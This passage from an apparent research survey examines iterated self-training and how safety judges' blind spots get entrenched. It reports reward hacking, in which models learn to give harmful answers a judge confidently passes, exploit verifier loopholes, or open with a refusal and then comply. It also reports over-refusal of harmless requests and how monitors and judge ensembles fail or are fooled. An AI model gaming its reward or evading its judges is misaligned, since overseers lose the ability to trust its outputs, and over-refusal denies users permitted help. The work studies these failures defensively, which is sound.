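Collapse isn't inevitable. In most of the early demonstrations, researchers discarded the old data in every round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that a model doesn't collapse if its synthetic data accumulate alongside the original data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites further work in which adding new real data in every round also prevented collapse.

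This works because a rare answer can't disappear from the data. In the earlier example, suppose one of the original 100 answers points out the danger, and developers keep every answer while adding 100 new ones per round. After nine rounds, answers that point out the danger still make up at least one in 1,000.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating data across rounds makes the final model perform worse than one trained only on real data, because the synthetic data eventually dominate. Training instead on the original data plus synthetic data from only the latest model avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small.

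Real data don't fix every problem with selection. In the image experiments, a limited amount of real data did not counteract examples that an attacker had chosen to mislead the model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also used unfiltered samples in their experiments and left human filtering of the kind used in preference training to future work.

STAR-S applied a version of this remedy to safety. To avoid collapse, Wu and colleagues mixed part of the first round's training data into later rounds and limited the number of rounds. They don't report results without these precautions, so it is unknown how much the precautions contributed to the model's steady improvement. The replayed examples were the model's own filtered output, so replay preserved the first round's variety along with any mistakes the filter had missed.

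Replay could also help prevent drift, but only if developers keep the old answers as well as the old prompts. In progressive misalignment, each pass reused the same 20 prompts, but the current model wrote new answers to them. Fine-tuning on the original answers kept the models safe. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't try adding those answers to the recursive loop. Doing so would show how many fixed examples it takes to stop the drift.

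## Whether training entrenches the scorer's blind spots

Training can also reward a model for exploiting the scorer's mistakes, whereas drift and collapse don't depend on those mistakes. A blind spot is a class of harmful answers that the scorer passes as safe. Training entrenches a blind spot when a growing share of the model's remaining harmful answers fall into it, because the same scorer can then correct a smaller share of them in later rounds.

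Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, distinguish two ways training can entrench a scorer's blind spots. Let $h$ be the share of all answers that are harmful, and $m$ the share that are harmful but pass as safe. In concentration, training reduces both the harm the scorer catches and the harm it misses, but reduces the first faster, so $m$ falls while its share of the remaining harm, $m/h$, rises. In escape, the model gives answers from the blind spot more often than before, so $m$ itself rises. A developer who tracks only $m/h$ can't tell whether the harm in the blind spot is shrinking or growing.

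The outcome of best-of-N distillation depends on how the scorer ranks the harmful answers it misses against safe answers. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers are harmful in ways the scorer recognizes, 0.1 percent are harmful in ways it misses, and the rest are safe. Five rounds of best-of-4, each distilled exactly, are equivalent to one best-of-1,024 search on the original model. If the missed answers outrank everything else, the final model gives one with probability $1-0.999^{1024}$, or about 0.64. The table shows how often the model gives a missed answer under this ranking and two others.

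| Rank of the harm that the scorer misses | Start | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above every safe answer | 0.1% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 64% |
| Tied with the safe answers | 0.1% | 0.125% | 0.125% | 0.125% |
| Below every safe answer, above the harm it catches | 0.1% | 0.003% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The first row shows escape. The second shows a scorer that outputs only yes or no, with ties broken at random. Once the search has removed the harm that the scorer catches, the harm it misses has grown by a quarter and has no further advantage. The third row shows concentration. The blind spot's share of the remaining harm rises from 0.5 percent to 27 percent after three rounds and 99 percent after five, but by then hardly any harm remains.

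### Evidence from a safety judge used as a reward

Lee and colleagues measured both outcomes in reinforcement learning, not in distilled search. Their main scorer was Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability that an answer is harmful, with no written explanation. Such judges are cheap, so developers often accept their confident verdicts and send only the uncertain ones to a stronger model. At the threshold used here, an answer passes without a second check if Jev's probability of harm is 7 percent or less. A harmful answer that passes this way is a confident miss.

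Before any training, Jev confidently missed 30 of 267 answers that people had labeled harmful, and it never confidently flagged a harmless one. Llama Guard 3, set to send the same share of answers for a second check, missed 29. The two judges had 15 misses in common, compared with about 3 if their mistakes were independent. Using Llama Guard as a second check would therefore have removed half of Jev's confident misses, rather than the almost nine-tenths it would have removed if the mistakes were independent. A newer version of Jev confidently missed 29, so the update hardly changed the size of the blind spot.

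The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for 300 steps. On harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus Jev's probability of harm. On other prompts, the reward was higher when the model did not refuse, and some runs added a reward for helpfulness. Two other judges, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, also graded the answers, but their grades did not affect the reward.

The table compares Llama's first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299, as judged by Qwen3Guard. Each pair of rows repeats the same training with a different random seed. The yes/no reward was 1 if Jev put the probability of harm below 50 percent, and 0 otherwise.

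| Reward | Harmful answers, $h$ | Confident misses, $m$ | Misses as a share of harm, $m/h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14% → 18% |
| Probability | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 13% → 32% |
| Probability and helpfulness | 7.7% → 3.0% | 1.25% → 0.47% | 16% → 15% |
| Probability and helpfulness | 13.2% → 1.7% | 1.43% → 0.47% | 11% → 28% |
| Yes/no | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14% → 24% |
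| Yes/no | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10% → 30% |

Confident misses became rarer in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the drop was statistically clear in seven. The models became safer overall, but in nine of the 11 runs confident misses made up a growing share of the remaining harm.

The yes/no reward led to escape in both Llama runs, although the judge was the same. Confident misses grew from 2.41 to 3.93 percent, more than the second row of the earlier table would allow. If training had only removed rejected answers and kept the rest in proportion, that increase would have required Jev to reject 39 percent of all answers, more than twice the share that was harmful. Attack success on HarmBench still fell from 28.7 percent to about 16 percent, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have accepted this reward.

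Lee and colleagues point to how little the yes/no reward distinguishes between answers. Training compares eight answers to the same prompt, and under this reward all eight scored the same for 92 percent of the harmful prompts. The model learned nothing from those comparisons, and the rest produced large updates. With the probability reward, 70 to 75 percent of the Llama comparisons were uninformative.

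The ranking of answers may matter too. A yes/no reward is the same for answers with harm probabilities of 5 percent and 0.1 percent, while the probability reward is higher for the second. If Jev usually gives its confident misses a slightly higher probability of harm than it gives safe answers, the probability reward puts those misses in the third row of the earlier table. Comparing the scores of confident misses and safe answers would test this explanation.

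The result for Jev's yes/no reward may not hold generally, because the researchers tested that reward only on Llama. When they used yes/no verdicts from another judge, GPT-4o-mini, confident misses rose slightly on Llama and fell slightly on Qwen, but neither change was clear. The rise under Jev's yes/no reward was clear only on medical and mental-health prompts, and gpt-oss's verdicts showed no clear change there. It is also uncertain how these results apply to distillation. Exact best-of-N distillation with a yes/no scorer would stop at the second row of the table, but these runs show that real training can go further.

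Adding the helpfulness reward gave the best HarmBench results on Llama. By the last checkpoint, attack success had fallen from 28.7 percent to 1.7 percent in one run and 3.3 percent in the other. Another model preferred the trained versions to the original in 59 and 53 percent of comparisons on everyday instructions. But the results varied a lot during training, and the run that ended at 1.7 percent had been at 11 percent a hundred steps earlier. Over-refusal also remained a problem, especially for Qwen. With the probability reward alone, it refused 48 and 77 percent of a difficult set of harmless requests, up from 18 percent.

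### When the measuring judge has the same blind spot

Qwen3Guard can itself miss enough harm to change an experiment's result. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with the open classifier WildGuard, again using its probability as the reward. In one run, harmful answers fell from 8.8 to 0.4 percent and confident misses hardly changed when Qwen3Guard labeled the answers. When gpt-oss labeled them, confident misses doubled from 0.95 to 2.01 percent. Most of the answers behind the increase opened with a refusal and then gave the requested content. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe. The average harm score on StrongREJECT also rose, which supports gpt-oss's labels.

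A human check of the Jev runs, however, found that the automated judges had greatly overstated how much harm was left in Jev's blind spot. Two people labeled 200 answers from the end of two Llama runs. Of 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, the final labels marked only 13 percent as harmful. But the two people agreed only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement), and they never both called the same one of those 60 answers harmful. Much of the remaining material seems to have been borderline.

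Stronger judges gave little extra protection. GPT-4o-mini caught none of the 10 confidently passed answers that the final labels marked as harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. People also disagreed about these answers, so it is unclear how many the judges got wrong. The human check didn't cover the yes/no runs or the WildGuard runs, where escape seemed most likely.

### Errors that become more convincing

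Mathematics avoids this uncertainty because researchers can check the final answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics in a self-rewarding loop, where the model accepted or rejected its own answers without seeing a reference solution. Zhou kept accuracy low by having the model answer without first reasoning, which left plenty of wrong answers that the model could mistakenly accept.

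The share of answers that the judge model accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy, measured by a hidden check against the true answers, stayed at about 20 percent. When Zhou used the true answers as the reward instead, the judge's pass rate didn't inflate in this way and accuracy rose slightly. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from preference training itself.

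A short formula shows which models are vulnerable. Let $a$ be the share of correct answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $g$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate exceeds the true accuracy by

$$(1-a)f-ag \;\le\; 1-a$$

A judge can overstate a model's accuracy by at most the share of the model's answers that are wrong. For a model that is right 20 percent of the time, that limit is 80 points, and in Zhou's experiment the judge overstated accuracy by 74. When models reasoned before answering and were right more than three-quarters of the time, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. Similarly, a judge can overstate a model's safety by at most the share of its answers that are harmful. That share is small on ordinary requests but large on jailbreaks that nearly always work, so the judge can overstate safety much more on those jailbreaks.

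Judges not used in training also accepted the new errors as correct. The table gives the share of the model's wrong answers that each judge accepted before and after the self-rewarding training.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

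Best-of-N search produced the same problem without any training. A small Qwen model wrote programs and chose among them by its own judgment. With one program per task, it overstated the share that passed the real tests by 20 percentage points. When it picked the best of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27 to 29 percent. A developer who distilled that search would be training mostly on wrong programs that looked right to the model.

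The effect doesn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the training with Gemma as both model and judge, the pass rate rose without a gain in accuracy in three of five runs and stayed roughly flat in the other two.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou attributes the failure to showing the judge an answer before it has worked out its own. A judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72 percent of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own final answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2 percent, even though the model's answer was in view throughout.

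A judge that works out its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7 percent here. Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. However, the judge has to be good enough to solve the problems. In the programming test, answering first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge less reliable.

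This guarantee doesn't directly apply to safety. A harmful request has many safe answers, so a judge can't write down a single correct one and look for a match. If it compared every answer with one safe refusal, it would reject most other safe answers, including more helpful ones. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work and suggests that the judge could commit to a set of criteria or a test instead.

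For the request to falsely accuse a neighbor of theft, the judge might first write that an answer is harmful if it contains a usable accusation or helps to invent evidence. It would then check the answer against those criteria. This could keep an opening refusal or a professional tone from affecting the verdict, so it might help with the answers that WildGuard misjudged. But if the request is disguised well enough, the judge will write the wrong criteria. Its standard for what counts as harm may also be wrong, and writing the criteria first won't correct that.

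*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) suggests that written criteria may not be enough. It tested 13 judges and found that most kept to their built-in idea of safety when the instructions defined it differently. For example, a judge trained to treat alcohol as acceptable may still accept it when instructed to treat it as unsafe. The judges were better at using facts they didn't already know. On 194 prompts containing recent slang or references, explaining the unfamiliar terms raised their average F1 score by 0.06. Explaining a new code word may therefore close a blind spot, but instructions may not change what a judge counts as unsafe.

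It is an open question whether committing to criteria first would reduce confident misses. Researchers could test this on answers that a judge has passed but that people agree are harmful.

### Which blind spot a model finds first

A judge may have many blind spots, and a model won't exploit all of them at once. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) tried to predict which one a model would exploit first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, using seven judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. Some accepted meaningless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

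Their measure, called exposure, multiplies how often the starting model produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that makes up 4 percent of answers and is wrongly accepted 63 percent of the time is rewarded about 6 times per step. A pattern that makes up only 0.3 percent of answers but is wrongly accepted 90 percent of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times per step.

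The model almost never produced these patterns on its own, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data at different rates. In 12 of 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit the judge. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 and the one the model had produced most often in only 2. The pattern with the highest exposure was also exploited first in six further runs with just two added patterns.

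Adding a rule against the pattern that had won an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps, because the model exploited another pattern instead. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first winner, so exposure predicts which pattern the model exploits first but not which one it ends up exploiting.

Exploitation occurred only on difficult problems. Most honest attempts at these failed, so a trick that passed was often one of the few rewarded answers in its group and had a large influence on training. The nearest equivalent in safety training would be a jailbreak that nearly always works. Almost every answer would be harmful, so a harmful answer wrongly scored as safe would be one of the few rewarded and would have a similarly large influence.

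Best-of-N also can't select an answer that the model never samples. If 0.1 percent of a model's answers come from a blind spot and developers draw four answers to each of 100 similar prompts, the chance that any of the 400 comes from that blind spot is about one in three. The exact calculation at the start of this section doesn't account for this sampling variation. Before distilling a search, developers could estimate its exposure to blind spots by sampling answers and having people check those that the scorer ranks highest. They would probably miss the rarest blind spots, and Lyu and colleagues tested only patterns that were already known.

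### Averaging several scorers

Developers often combine several reward models or judges, so that a bad answer has to get past more than one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for this. If the average of the scorers is close to the true reward, training on that average also improves the true reward. Averaging can bring the scores closer to the truth by canceling mistakes specific to one scorer, but it doesn't cancel mistakes the scorers share.

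Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose each of $J$ judges has errors of the same variance, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. Averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. In their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. By this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and with such a correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

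Search magnifies the error that remains after averaging the judges' scores. If the errors in the averaged score have variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, picking the highest-scoring of $K$ answers overstates its quality by at most about $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, apart from any error that affects all answers to a prompt equally. Using four independent judges instead of one would halve this limit, but four judges with correlated errors, equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, would reduce it by only 18 percent. The limit doesn't apply to the heavy-tailed errors that cause safety hacking.

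On mathematics problems, the search selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often when it averaged five judges than when it used one. None of the more complicated ways of combining the judges clearly beat averaging.

Checking where judges disagree doesn't reveal shared mistakes either. If every judge overrates the same harmful answer by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the answer were that good. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can distinguish the two cases from the judges' scores alone without further assumptions, so changing the judge, as in the SELF-REDTEAM experiment, couldn't rule out shared mistakes.

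Training can also teach a model to exploit an ensemble of judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average verdict of four models from different families. Accuracy on school mathematics improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. Zhou trained a model to satisfy three judges at once. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent, and the share accepted by a fourth judge outside the reward rose from 56 to 85 percent. Using judges with different blind spots should slow this exploitation, but these judges' blind spots overlapped too much.

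### Why training can't reveal its own accepted errors

The same limit applies to everything developers record during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a scorer that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. It compares a world where all the accepted answers are correct with one where some are wrong. The scorer gives the same rewards in both, so the answers, rewards and model updates follow the same pattern. No monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two worlds.

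For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can be sure of removing wrong answers while keeping correct ones. An adjustment that helps in one case could do harm if the correct and wrong answers were swapped. Moya and colleagues also show how errors can reinforce themselves. As wrong answers make up more of the accepted answers, they contribute more to the next update, which increases their share further unless learning to give correct answers counteracts it.

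In one experiment, a small language model had to replace digits according to a rule, and the scorer checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a wrong answer whose last two digits were correct, so the model could get the reward by copying it. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the scorer accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2 percent were correct, compared with 97.2 percent when they checked all of them. The task made cheating unusually easy because the model had learned to copy the wrong answers before reinforcement learning began, but the result shows that outside checks can work without covering every answer. Safety training would have to get these checks from people or a better judge, and the weak agreement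 in Lee and colleagues' human check suggests that some of the labels would be unreliable.

### KataGo's persistent weakness

The longest record of attempts to remove a blind spot from a system trained by expert iteration comes from Go. KataGo is a superhuman Go program that improves by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described an attack that wins by capturing a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, because KataGo fails to detect that the group is in danger. Amateurs can beat the attacking program, yet it won 97 percent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo.

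The rules of Go determine the final score, so the score wasn't the source of the error. But KataGo's tree search stops before the end of the game and relies on its neural network to evaluate unfinished positions. If the network misjudges ring-shaped groups, the search can miss the danger too. Self-play may never expose the mistake, because the opponent is the same network and has not learned to exploit it.

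In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. Newer versions learned to beat the original attacker. Researchers then trained the attacker further against one of these versions, and it started winning again. They thought that training KataGo much more against such attacks might eventually make them require too much compute to be practical.

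In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses. One defense alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, in case the original type of network was responsible for the vulnerability. The third column gives the number of search steps the defending program used for each move.

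| Defending program | Attacker | Search steps | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained on this version | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defense | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defense | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Retrained on the transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

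All of these attackers used some version of the ring. A person would find the variations about equally easy to handle, but a program that had learned to defend against one often lost to another. The researchers also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It beat the December 2023 version in 91 percent of games at 512 search steps.

After the nine rounds, the program almost always beat the earlier attackers, and the new attacker's success rate fell from 81 percent to 4 percent when the program searched 4,096 steps per move. Even so, training that attacker took less than 5 percent of the computation spent on the defended program.

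Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, though they didn't test this directly. They suggest training against a much wider variety of attacks, or using methods that keep many different opponents in training. For a safety loop, the closest equivalent of the developer's first defense is adding known jailbreaks to the next round's prompts. If those jailbreaks then rarely succeeded, that would be poor evidence that the blind spot was gone. As in Go, developers would have to test the model against an attacker that had trained against the repaired version.
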